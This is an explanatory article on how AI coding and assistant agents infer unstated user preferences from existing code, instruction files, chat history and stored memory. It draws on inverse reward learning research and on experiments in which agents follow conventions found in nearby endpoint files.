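# How AI agents infer user preferences from workspace context, interaction history and memory

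## What does an agent have to go on besides the request?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files, editing them or making a booking. The agent software is the program that assembles the text the model receives and executes the actions it chooses. People tend to give agents short requests, which almost never cover everything they care about. The agent fills in the rest from the files it works among, the person's earlier conversations, a page of standing instructions and notes from past sessions. Inferring a preference means concluding from such material what somebody wants on a point they did not raise. Correct inferences often go unnoticed because the result just looks like competent work.

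### One request, six open choices

Suppose a team runs a web service for managing tasks, and somebody asks an agent to add an endpoint, meaning an address at which the service answers requests. The new endpoint, `GET /projects/<id>/tasks/<id>`, should look up one task and return it as JSON, a common text format for data. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran coding agents on exactly this job, with small additions where a choice needed them. The description is enough to write working code. It is not enough to settle which working code to write:

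| Open choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a number, `"id": 1` | a string, `"id": "1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a yes/no field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the response | the task on its own | the task inside a wrapper, `{"data": {...}}` |
| Task not found | the endpoint's own code returns the error | the code raises `NotFound` and a central routine builds the error |
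| Turning a priority into a label | a chain of if-statements | a lookup table |

The researchers' hidden tests accept either option in every row, so the agent can't learn from passing them which one the team would prefer. The choice matters more in some rows than in others. A phone app written to read numbers may break when it gets strings, whereas nobody outside the team will see the lookup table.

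An agent with no further evidence still fills in these points. When Zhu and colleagues deleted every existing endpoint from the project, the four agents they tested chose the same default for each row (numeric identifiers, `project_id`, no wrapper and so on) in 359 of 360 runs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses the phrase "best guess" for what the company's models should do when neither user nor developer has specified a preference. These defaults make finished work hard to interpret, because an agent that used numeric identifiers in the new endpoint could have studied the team's code and matched it, or used its default without looking at the code.

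Personal assistants face the same problem with less information. "Book us a table for Friday" doesn't specify the cuisine, price, time, distance or whether anyone is vegetarian, and there is no test suite to catch a bad choice. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a user asks for a trip to London with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. In the recommended reply, the assistant assumes the user prefers non-stop flights and has a budget of $4,000, and checks both with the user before booking anything.

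### Standards that people would not think to mention

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic trains its Claude models towards, including what a model should attend to when someone gives it a task. The model should consider the person's immediate desires (the specific outcome requested, read neither too literally nor too liberally) and final goals (the motive behind the request). It should also consider background desiderata, which are "implicit standards and preferences" that a response ought to meet even though nobody has stated them, and the user's autonomy and wellbeing.

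The example given of a background desideratum is that a programmer probably does not want Claude to switch to a different programming language. By definition, these are also standards the user might not mention even if asked to spell out their final goals. In the endpoint case, the immediate desire is an endpoint that returns a task, and the final goal might be a screen in an app that displays it. Numeric identifiers belong with the background desiderata. A developer who has typed `task.id` for three years may not think of it as a choice, and so could not list it if asked. A questionnaire at the start would therefore recover some of these standards and miss others, which the agent has to infer from evidence.

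Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not assume more about what the user "really" wants than is reasonable, and that it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI similarly tells its models to read instructions in the light of contextual cues, background knowledge and user history, and to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that they don't ask trivial questions. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always match it.

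### Four sources of evidence

| Source | Who wrote it | Does it state a preference or suggest one? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace context: the code and documents where the agent works | Colleagues past and present, outside contributors, other agents | Mostly suggests | Until someone rewrites it |
| Interaction history: the user's earlier conversations, edits and actions | The user and the assistant between them | Either | Depends on the product |
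| Instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | Usually the user or the team | States | Until someone edits it |
| Stored memory: notes the system keeps for later sessions | Often the model | Either | Until someone, or the system, edits or deletes it |

A stated preference is one the user put into words. An inferred preference is one the user never stated but the agent concludes from evidence. Using a stated preference in a new situation nearly always involves some inference, which is usually harmless. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account, but the user only said they like Thai food, so ChatGPT would be inferring that they want it for lunch today.

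Existing code is evidence of what a team wants, because a team that wanted string identifiers would probably have written them. But a precedent like this doesn't show the reason for the choice. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a chain of if-statements where a lookup table would do. An old requirement may have forced it, or one developer may have preferred it. The chain is worth preserving if it meets a requirement but may not be if it was only a preference, and the code looks the same in both cases.

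Instruction files avoid this problem, at least in principle, because somebody has written the preference down. *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, OpenAI's guide to instruction files for its coding agent Codex, includes sample entries that state a preference for one package installer over another and request that the agent ask before adding new dependencies. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that writes a first instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, automatically. According to Anthropic, the model analyses the codebase and fills the file with the conventions it discovers. Unless someone reviews the file, preferences the model inferred will read as if a person had stated them.

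Stored memories are the most mixed of the four. ChatGPT's saved memories are details the user explicitly asked it to keep, while a separate setting lets it draw more loosely on past chats. In Claude Code, a feature called auto memory lets the model write notes for itself. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: the user's role and working preferences, corrections the user gave and approaches the user confirmed, ongoing project work, and pointers to outside information. A note can remain after the conversation it came from is deleted, leaving a conclusion without the exchange that would show how the system reached it. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, and OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

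### How each source reaches the model

Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. The larger Claude windows hold a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh window, and the model can use evidence from the user's past, the team's habits or the rest of the disk only after some of it has been added to the window as text.

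That text arrives as a list of messages, each labeled with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and assistant messages from the model. In Anthropic's slightly different terms, the company that builds a product usually puts its instructions in the system prompt, the text at the start of the input. Tool messages carry the text a tool returns when the model takes an action such as opening a file. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the agent software runs the tool and appends the result to the list, and the model reads the longer list and writes its next message. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

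Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a Claude Code session with representative token counts, and the proportions are striking. Before the user types anything, the window already holds about 7,850 tokens:

- 4,200 of built-in instructions
- 680 of the model's own memory notes
- 320 from the user's personal `CLAUDE.md`
- 1,800 from the project's `CLAUDE.md`
- 850 of details about the machine and the available tools and skills

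The user then asks the agent to fix a login bug, in a request of 45 tokens. The agent opens four files (6,900 tokens) and searches the codebase (600 tokens), and the software adds two sets of rules that apply to the opened files (670 tokens). By the time the agent starts to explain the bug, the user's request makes up less than 0.3% of the text in its context.

These sources enter the context window in different ways. Codex reads its `AGENTS.md` files before it does any work and joins them from the most general to the most specific. Claude Code inserts `CLAUDE.md` as a user message directly after the system prompt, so a convention that a colleague wrote last year has the same label as the request the user just typed. OpenAI also uses the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so the label on a message is poor evidence of who wrote it.

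The software also inserts memory as text, up to a limit. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The detailed notes are in separate files that the agent has to open itself.

An agent sees most code only after opening the files, because loading everything in advance would use too many tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish static context, which is present before the agent's first move and uses tokens in every session, from dynamic context, which uses tokens only in the turns that need it. In the endpoint example, the file that lists tasks may show that identifiers are numbers, but an agent that writes the endpoint after opening only the database definitions won't see that file. Choosing which files to open is therefore part of inferring what the user wants.

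The agent's context window includes the current conversation, but it includes material from earlier ones only if the software searches them or has already turned them into memories. Even details of the current conversation can be lost. When a Claude Code session approaches the limit of its window, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, then reloads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk. An instruction such as "Use string identifiers" may be missing from the summary if the user only typed it into the chat, so Anthropic advises users to put instructions they want to persist in that file.

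An agent can use a file as evidence of what the user wants without treating it as a command. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside tool results and shared documents as information, and OpenAI gives tool messages no authority by default. For example, an existing endpoint that returns numeric identifiers can be good evidence of what the team wants, but it doesn't oblige the agent to use them. How to choose between conflicting sources is a separate problem.

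### Is it current, does it apply, and whose is it?

Say the agent does open the right file and finds numeric identifiers. It could still be wrong to conclude that the user wants them.

The code may be out of date. For example, the team may have agreed last month to move to strings but not yet changed the old endpoints. Memories have the same problem. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to go stale over time; a note that the user is travelling to Singapore in July is useful until August. Claude Code records when each memory note was written, which helps, but the date doesn't show whether the user still agrees with the note.

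Even code that is up to date may not cover the case at hand. Every preference has a scope: the people, projects, tasks and period to which it applies. Someone who likes Thai food at lunch may not want it at a client dinner. For some sources, location indicates part of the scope. Claude Code has separate locations for an organisation's instructions, a user's preferences across all projects, conventions the whole team shares, and one person's notes on a single project. Code doesn't mark the scope of its conventions in this way. The test project in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had endpoints for tasks and endpoints for projects, and the researchers could make the two groups follow different conventions. An agent adding a task endpoint could not tell from the files alone whether a habit from the project endpoints applied to it.

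Last, the preference may belong to somebody else. Provenance is the record of who expressed a preference, when, and in what setting. It is often the first thing lost when text moves from a conversation into a note and then into a later context window. A memory that reads "prefers string identifiers" could have come from the user, from a colleague's message that the user pasted in, or from the assistant's own suggestion that the user never rejected. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards checking with the user before taking any potentially costly action when an instruction's provenance is unclear.

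## Why can what people leave behind show what they want?

Inferring that a team wants numbers because its existing endpoints return numbers requires an argument, and the clearest version comes from research on household robots. Suppose Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door, and a vase she hasn't mentioned stands on the shortest route. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door will walk straight over the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that the robot still has some evidence of what Alice wants, because the vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room for some time.

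Suppose a woman often walks across a room, and a vase there is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The intact vase therefore suggests that she has been avoiding it. The carpet is much less informative, since it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

The same reasoning applies to any place where people have acted for a while, because they have already shaped it towards what they want. It is most useful for preferences that people forget to mention because their surroundings already satisfy them. The developer who has typed `task.id` for three years has such a preference.

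What people leave behind is informative about their preferences when it took effort to make or maintain. As Shah and Krasheninnikov explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), keeping a vase intact takes some trouble, so it would rarely happen unless Alice cared. A vase gathers dust under almost any set of preferences, so the dust reveals little about hers. In the endpoint project, a central routine for building error messages is informative in the same way as the intact vase, because somebody had to write it and send every error through it.

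### The probability of an intact vase

The robot can represent what Alice might want as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number for how much she likes it. Shah and colleagues assume that this number is a weighted sum of features, such as how many vases are broken and whether she is standing on carpet. The robot doesn't know the weights, written $\theta$. A large negative weight on broken vases means that Alice cares about keeping vases intact.

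The robot sees only the present state, $s_0$. It did not watch Alice during the $T$ steps that led up to it, so it has to consider every sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$ that could have ended there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\,a_{-T},\,\ldots,\,s_{-1},\,a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of one possible past. It is the chance that things began in state $s_{-T}$, multiplied at each step by $\pi_t$, the chance that someone with preferences $\theta$ would take that action, and by $P$, the chance that the action would lead to the next state. Adding these probabilities over all the pasts that end in $s_0$ gives the likelihood of the present state under those preferences.

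A single state can reveal a lot about what someone wants. In a made-up example, Alice has crossed a room ten times, and someone indifferent to vases would take the route through the vase half the time. If she is indifferent, the vase survives all ten crossings with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If she cares and slips up on 1% of crossings, it survives with probability 0.90. But if the vase stands in a corner she never passes, it survives whether or not she cares, so finding it intact is no evidence of her preference.

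### A model of someone who makes mistakes

The term $\pi_t$ requires a model of how people act on their preferences. Shah and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Treating Alice as a perfect planner instead would rule out her true preferences if she took one clumsy step.

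Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Many models of a person's behaviour may match the same observed averages, such as how often she walks on carpet. The principle of maximum causal entropy is to pick the one that leaves her actions as unpredictable as possible, since a more predictable model would build in assumptions that the data don't support. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on chance events still to come.

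In the resulting model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is roughly the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Given two actions with equal $Q$, she picks each half the time. If one action's $Q$ is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, more than 99%. An observer can therefore detect a strong preference from very few choices but may need many to detect a mild one.

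The model treats a poor choice as a random mistake, so no behaviour is strictly impossible under it, as Gleave and Toyer point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They also describe a problem that no model of this type solves: many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them differ only in situations the person never faced. For example, an agent adding a seventh endpoint to a codebase may find that the existing six fit both "always use numbers" and "use numbers for tasks", but that the two rules give different answers for the new one.

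### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the weights that make the present state most likely:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Work out how a person with those weights would act, and consider the pasts that end in the observed state.
3. For each past, calculate which change to the weights would make it more likely. Average these changes, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given the observed state.
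4. Adjust the weights and repeat.

Listing every possible past would take far too long, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming, which computes the parts that different pasts share once and reuses the results. The robot then plans with the sum of two rewards, one inferred from the room and one from its instructions. A setting controls the balance between them.

The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the instructions left something out. They compared it with a robot that followed only the instructions and with two that also tried not to disturb their surroundings. One was penalized for any change to the features of the starting state, and the other for making states harder to reach.

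| Test | What the robot should do | Instructions alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Reach the door without breaking the vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Also leave a moving train unbroken | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Go on harvesting, with no instructions at all | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
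| Batteries, task stated in full | Reach the door and keep the train running | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, train not mentioned | The same | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Faraway vase | Spare a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the harder battery test, both cautious robots treated using up a battery as damage. RLSP took into account that a battery was missing while the train still ran, and it inferred that Alice wanted the train running. It also gave batteries a negative weight, because a dislike of batteries would predict nearly the same scene as a desire for a running train.

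The robot using RLSP broke the faraway vase because the algorithm was given Alice's starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When the researchers instead had the algorithm account for every possible starting point, some simulated routes passed the vase, and the robot didn't break it.

The assumed length of the past also matters. If Alice has been around for longer, the intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares about it, but the picked apples are weaker evidence that she wants apples. Someone who picked only two in a hundred steps can't have wanted them very much. Similarly, a convention that has survived years of edits to the surrounding code is better evidence of what people want than one in a file from last week, provided those edits gave people a real chance to change it.

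These demonstrations use tiny worlds and make demanding assumptions. The researchers chose the features by hand, and the robot knows exactly how its world works. Without that knowledge, it couldn't tell what Alice had caused from what would have happened anyway. People also want some things that they made no effort to bring about. RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, because they didn't put it there.

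The inferred reward can also conflict with an instruction, because it tends to favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually requires a change. Adding the inferred reward to the reward for the instructed task is a crude way to settle the conflict, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about it and ask what she wants. They also doubt whether a robot should act on a task it has only inferred, as in the apple test, since it might do that task instead of the one she requested.

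### From grid worlds to moving bodies

RLSP needs to enumerate states, which is impractical in realistic environments. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) replaces the enumeration with sampling. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to propose the action that probably led to a given state, and another to propose the state before that action. Repeating these two steps produces a plausible past. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current guess at the reward, and compares the two runs. If the forward run breaks a vase that is intact in the backward one, the algorithm lowers the reward weight on broken vases. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand.

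The researchers tested this on simulated bodies in a physics engine. They gave the algorithm, Deep RLSP, one or more snapshots of a body that another program had already trained to perform a task. Deep RLSP learned to run from a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, with an average score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the program that had trained on the true reward. Ten snapshots raised its score to 6,917. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from one snapshot, though somewhat erratically, and needed 50 to copy a jumping gait closely.

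A much cruder method, which ignored the past and rewarded the body for looking like the snapshot, did surprisingly well. From one snapshot, it scored 12,443 at running backwards, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP. A snapshot includes speeds as well as positions, so it nearly specifies the task. But the crude method did not reproduce the balancing or jumping, and in the battery test it learned that the robot should never use up a battery. An agent that makes new code look like the old code will often get it right, but it runs a similar risk, because resemblance alone doesn't show which features the programmers cared about and which were incidental.

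Deep RLSP still needs a simulator, and its backward networks were hard to train. Errors piled up so quickly that it looked back only ten steps. Nobody could run it on a software project's history. But agents can still apply its basic idea to each feature of their surroundings, by comparing how likely the feature would be if the people there wanted it with how likely it would be if they didn't.

### Six handlers with numeric identifiers

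That question is easy to put to the endpoint project. A handler is the function that answers requests at one endpoint. Suppose the agent finds six, all returning numeric identifiers, and compares two possibilities: the team wants numbers, or the team doesn't care. Before looking, it considers them equally likely. It assumes that each handler would use numbers with probability 0.95 if the team wants them and 0.8 if it doesn't care, since numbers are a common default. All of these values are invented for illustration. Bayes' rule then gives

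$$P(\text{wants numbers} \mid \text{six of six}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95^6}{0.5 \times 0.95^6 + 0.5 \times 0.8^6} \approx \frac{0.735}{0.735 + 0.262} \approx 0.74$$

Six out of six handlers raise the agent's confidence that the team has a preference only from 0.5 to 0.74, because an indifferent team would have produced the same six about a quarter of the time. Whether 0.74 is enough to go ahead without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

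Raising each probability to the sixth power also assumes that the handlers are independent pieces of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices that reveal a reward, including demonstrations, instructions, switching a robot off, and leaving shoes neatly lined up by the door. They multiply the probabilities of several such choices only if the choices are independent given the reward. For the handlers, this means that once the agent knows what the team wants, seeing one handler shouldn't help it predict the next.

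Copying breaks that condition. If a developer wrote one handler and pasted it five times, there was one decision about identifiers, and the calculation should count it once:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.8} \approx 0.54$$

The files look identical in both cases. The table shows the answer for these two cases and a few other histories, with the prior kept at 0.5 and the 0.95 applied wherever the developers had a choice.

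| How the handlers came about | Chance of a number if the team doesn't care | Probability that the team wants numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate decisions | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Six copies of one template | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| Three copies each of two templates | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| Six separate decisions, with tools that favour numbers | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| One decision, with tools that favour strings | 0.2 | 0.83 |
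| Six handlers written when only numbers would work | 1 | 0.50 |

### Where the count misleads

Tool defaults weaken the evidence even when each handler was written separately. If the team's tools produce numbers unless somebody intervenes, a team with no preference would end up with numbers too. A single handler that goes against the default is stronger evidence than six that follow it, because someone had to make an effort to depart from the default. Coding agents also have defaults, and Zhu and colleagues found that they share them. So if an agent wrote all six handlers without guidance, they mostly reflect the agent's habits. The team's acceptance of them is still some evidence, though perhaps only that nobody objected.

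A constraint can mislead an agent more than a default can. Suppose the company's old phone app, retired last year, could read only numbers. The developers had no choice while the app was in use, so the handlers fit every possible preference equally well, including a wish for strings. An agent that doesn't know about the app might give equal prior weight to a third possibility, that the team wants strings, and assume that such a team would use a number in a given handler with probability 0.05. After six numeric handlers, it would put the chance that the team wants strings at about one in 64 million, when it should still be one in three.

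Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper packet, and a watching robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In simulations, the error often had no effect on what the robot did, and the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch they tried. But the losses could be large when the robot wrongly believed the best option was available to the person and also overlooked some of her real options. Her choice could then be the worst of the options the robot thought she had, and the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

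The calculation also assumes that the team shares a single preference. If four handlers use numbers and two use strings, the formula gives a probability of only 0.11 that the team wants numbers, which suggests indifference. But the project may have two authors with strong, opposing preferences. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which assumes that one person shaped the surroundings, although in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another. To infer what the person making the current request wants, the agent would need to know who wrote each handler.

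### When behaviour and preference come apart

Economists object more generally that people often do things that don't reflect their interests, so even a perfect record of behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make a gap between behaviour and interests more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Several have close equivalents in a codebase. Accepting a framework's default is a passive choice, and a shortcut taken before a deadline saves time now but causes trouble later. The maximum causal entropy model doesn't capture this well, because it treats departures from a person's best option as random, while a tendency to accept defaults consistently shifts choices toward the default.

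This is a serious objection to reading preferences directly from behaviour, but a weaker one to methods that also model why people behaved as they did. Beshears and colleagues discuss six approaches to recovering what people want, including looking at decisions people had to make actively and at the choices of well-informed people. For an agent, the obvious first step is to account for the constraints people faced. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes what a person might prefer and estimates how likely each of their actions would be under each proposal. The system then combines these estimates using standard Bayesian inference. In its restaurant tests, the inference should change with which restaurants are open, since walking past a closed one is little evidence of taste.

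The same correction works on the handlers. Suppose four of the six date from the time of the old app, which constrained the developers, and the other two came later, when they were free to choose. The agent then counts only the two later handlers and gets 0.59. It would get 0.74 if it ignored the app, and 0.5 if it discarded the code as evidence.

What people leave behind shows only part of what they want, and sometimes none of it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that knows Bob's schedule can avoid concluding that he likes mess, but it still can't tell how clean he would like the room to be.

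## How do agents infer a project's conventions from its code?

A program can learn a team's conventions from which choices are common in the team's code, without any theory of what the team wants. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) describes Naturalize, a tool that does this for names and formatting. The researchers were interested in practices that emerge in a project without anyone writing them down. Programmers often break these conventions, and their colleagues object. Of 169 code reviews sampled at Microsoft, 38% included comments about conventions.

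Naturalize uses an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each token of code is, given the few tokens before it. The researchers used sequences of five, so a snippet $y$ with $N$ tokens gets the score

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\log P(y_m \mid y_{m-4},\ldots,y_{m-1})$$

A higher score means the snippet looks more like the rest of the project. To check a variable name, Naturalize collects other names that appear in similar surroundings, substitutes each one and compares the scores. It suggests a new name only if the score rises by more than a set margin. In one Microsoft review, a colleague objected that `res` was too vague for a parameter holding query results, and the author changed it to `queryResults`. Naturalize could have flagged the name earlier. It would be very unlikely to suggest `i`, which is a common name but rarely follows the type `QueryResults`. Where a project has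 no consistent convention, no candidate raises the score enough and the tool makes no suggestion.

The researchers tested Naturalize on ten Java projects by training it on every file but one and testing whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. When they set it to make suggestions in half of the places where it could, 94% of its suggestions were correct. They also submitted 18 of its renamings to five projects, whose developers accepted 14. But a model that processes five tokens at a time can't learn that every endpoint in a project sends its errors through a central routine.

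### Search, open and imitate

Coding agents can pick up a project's conventions because a language model can read several whole files at once. Most don't build a separate model of the project first. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026), Claude Code moves through the folders, searches for exact text, opens files and follows references from one file to another. It searches the current files rather than an index, which could still list a function under a name the team changed two weeks ago. But the agent needs some idea of where to look. If it searches a billion lines for a vague pattern, the results will fill its context window before it starts work.

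Once the relevant files are in the context window, the model can continue their patterns without formulating a rule. Agent developers also instruct models to follow existing code. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that tells the model to follow existing patterns, helpers, naming and formatting, to give a reason if it must depart from them, and to search for "prior art" before writing a new helper function. The instructions for Google's Gemini CLI, which simonw published in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, also tell the agent to "rigorously adhere" to project conventions. Some of what looks like inference is therefore the agent following a general instruction, although it still has to work out what the conventions are.

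### Six endpoint files in two groups

The best controlled evidence on how agents do this comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose endpoint task and six open choices appeared earlier. They ran 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex. Each trial started from a fresh copy of a project, and the researchers repeated every combination of agent and condition 15 times. The main experiment had three stages:

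- **Stage 1** removed every existing endpoint, which revealed the agents' shared defaults.
- **Stage 2** restored six endpoint files and varied which of them used each option.
- **Stage 3** set all six files against a target option, then gave the agent a written rule, a code example, both or neither.

When the project had no endpoints, agents chose the default in 359 of 360 runs. When all six files used the opposite of the default, agents followed the files, also in 359 of 360 runs. For example, agents chose a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs on the empty project, but in none of 60 once every endpoint used a chain of if-statements.

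The task description in Stage 2 told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any. The experiment therefore shows that agents can identify a consistent convention and apply it when asked, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. It also doesn't show that the agents were almost certain about what the team wanted, since matching the existing string identifiers is sensible whether or not the team cares about them.

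The conditions in which the files disagreed are more informative. Three of the six files handled tasks (create, update and list) and the other three did the same for projects. The new endpoint was for a task, so Zhu and colleagues call the task files local and the project files sibling-resource files (a resource is a kind of thing the service manages). They converted one, two or three files in one group to the alternative option and left the other group unchanged. The table gives total results across all four agents, with 60 runs per cell except where marked.

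| Alternative option | One task file | Two task files | All three task files | All three project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String identifiers | 13 of 59 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| `projectId` | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Response in a wrapper | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| `is_completed` | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Central error routine | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
| Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |
| **All six** | **21%** | **49%** | **96%** | **4%** |

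When three task files conflicted with three project files, agents followed the task files 96% of the time and the project files 4% of the time, even though both sets contained the same amount of code. Failure to open the project files can't fully explain this. Sonnet had the project files in its context in all 45 runs where those files used string identifiers, and it explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of them, but it still followed the task files.

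The project files still had some influence when they agreed with the task files. When only the task files contained a wrapper, Sonnet used a wrapper in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9 of 15. When the project files contained one too, both models used it in all 15 runs.

Agents seem to weigh the files differently depending on the choice, and they also differ from one another. With two converted files, only one run in 60 used `is_completed`, so agents weren't simply following the majority of the task files. They weren't following the majority of all six files either, since 49 runs used string identifiers when only two files had been converted. With a single converted file, Sonnet used string identifiers in 10 of 15 runs and gpt-6-sol in one, but Sonnet used the lookup table in only 4 runs and gpt-6-sol in 12.

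### One file can outweigh two

Adding a converted file changes which files carry the alternative as well as how many do. To separate these, Zhu and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved the alternative between the create, update and list files for tasks. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of 15, that used the alternative:

| Agent and alternative | Create | Update | List | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
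|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, string identifiers | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |
| gpt-6-sol, string identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Opus, string identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet, `projectId` | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

With two string examples, gpt-6-sol's use of strings ranged from never to always, depending on which two files contained the examples. For Sonnet and `projectId`, one example in the list file had a larger effect than two in the other files. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus.

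The list file was influential wherever placement mattered. A plausible reason is that agents may use the most similar file as a template, and listing tasks is the existing job most like fetching a single task, since both only read data. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also can't show whether agents preferred the task files to the project files because they were closer in subject or because they were in a different place.

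A programmer might well copy the most closely related file too, and that is often the right choice. But it means an agent's result can depend on a detail the user never thinks about. A user who knows which file is the best example can avoid this by naming it. Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends doing so because Claude "can infer intent, but it can't read your mind".

### A written rule against six examples

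In Stage 3, no existing file supported the target. Zhu and colleagues tested string identifiers and the response wrapper with Sonnet and gpt-6-sol. They counted a run as a success only if it passed the hidden tests and used the target.

| Guidance in the task description | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example showing the target | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

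The code example worked in every run for gpt-6-sol. For Sonnet, it worked in 8 of 15 runs with the wrapper and in none of 15 with string identifiers, even though a single string example had influenced Sonnet more easily than any other agent in Stage 2.

The written rule stated that it took precedence over the existing handlers, while the code example included no such statement. That difference could account for much of the gap between them, so the result doesn't establish that agents follow prose better than code. A snippet on its own is one more precedent, and the agent has to guess whether the user meant it to replace the other six. Zhu and colleagues got equally good results when they put the rule in the instruction file, with 60 successes out of 60 for each location.

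### Does this hold in real projects?

The test project was small and built only for the experiment, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing handlers to follow assigned patterns, then asked agents for a new endpoint without saying which pattern to use. For error handling, 948 of 960 runs passed the tests, and all 945 that the researchers could classify followed the local pattern. Changing the sibling files made no difference.

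Agents' use of the wrapper was less predictable. In 207 runs where the local handlers had no wrapper, no agent added one. Where the local handlers had one, agents used it in 148 of 210 runs. Sonnet used it in every run in two of the projects but in none of its 30 runs in the Go project, while gpt-6-sol used it in at least 11 of every set of 15 runs. When the local handlers had no wrapper, adding a rule to the instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

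The preference for local code therefore extends beyond one toy application, but the tests on real projects covered only two of the six choices and didn't measure the effects of file count or placement.

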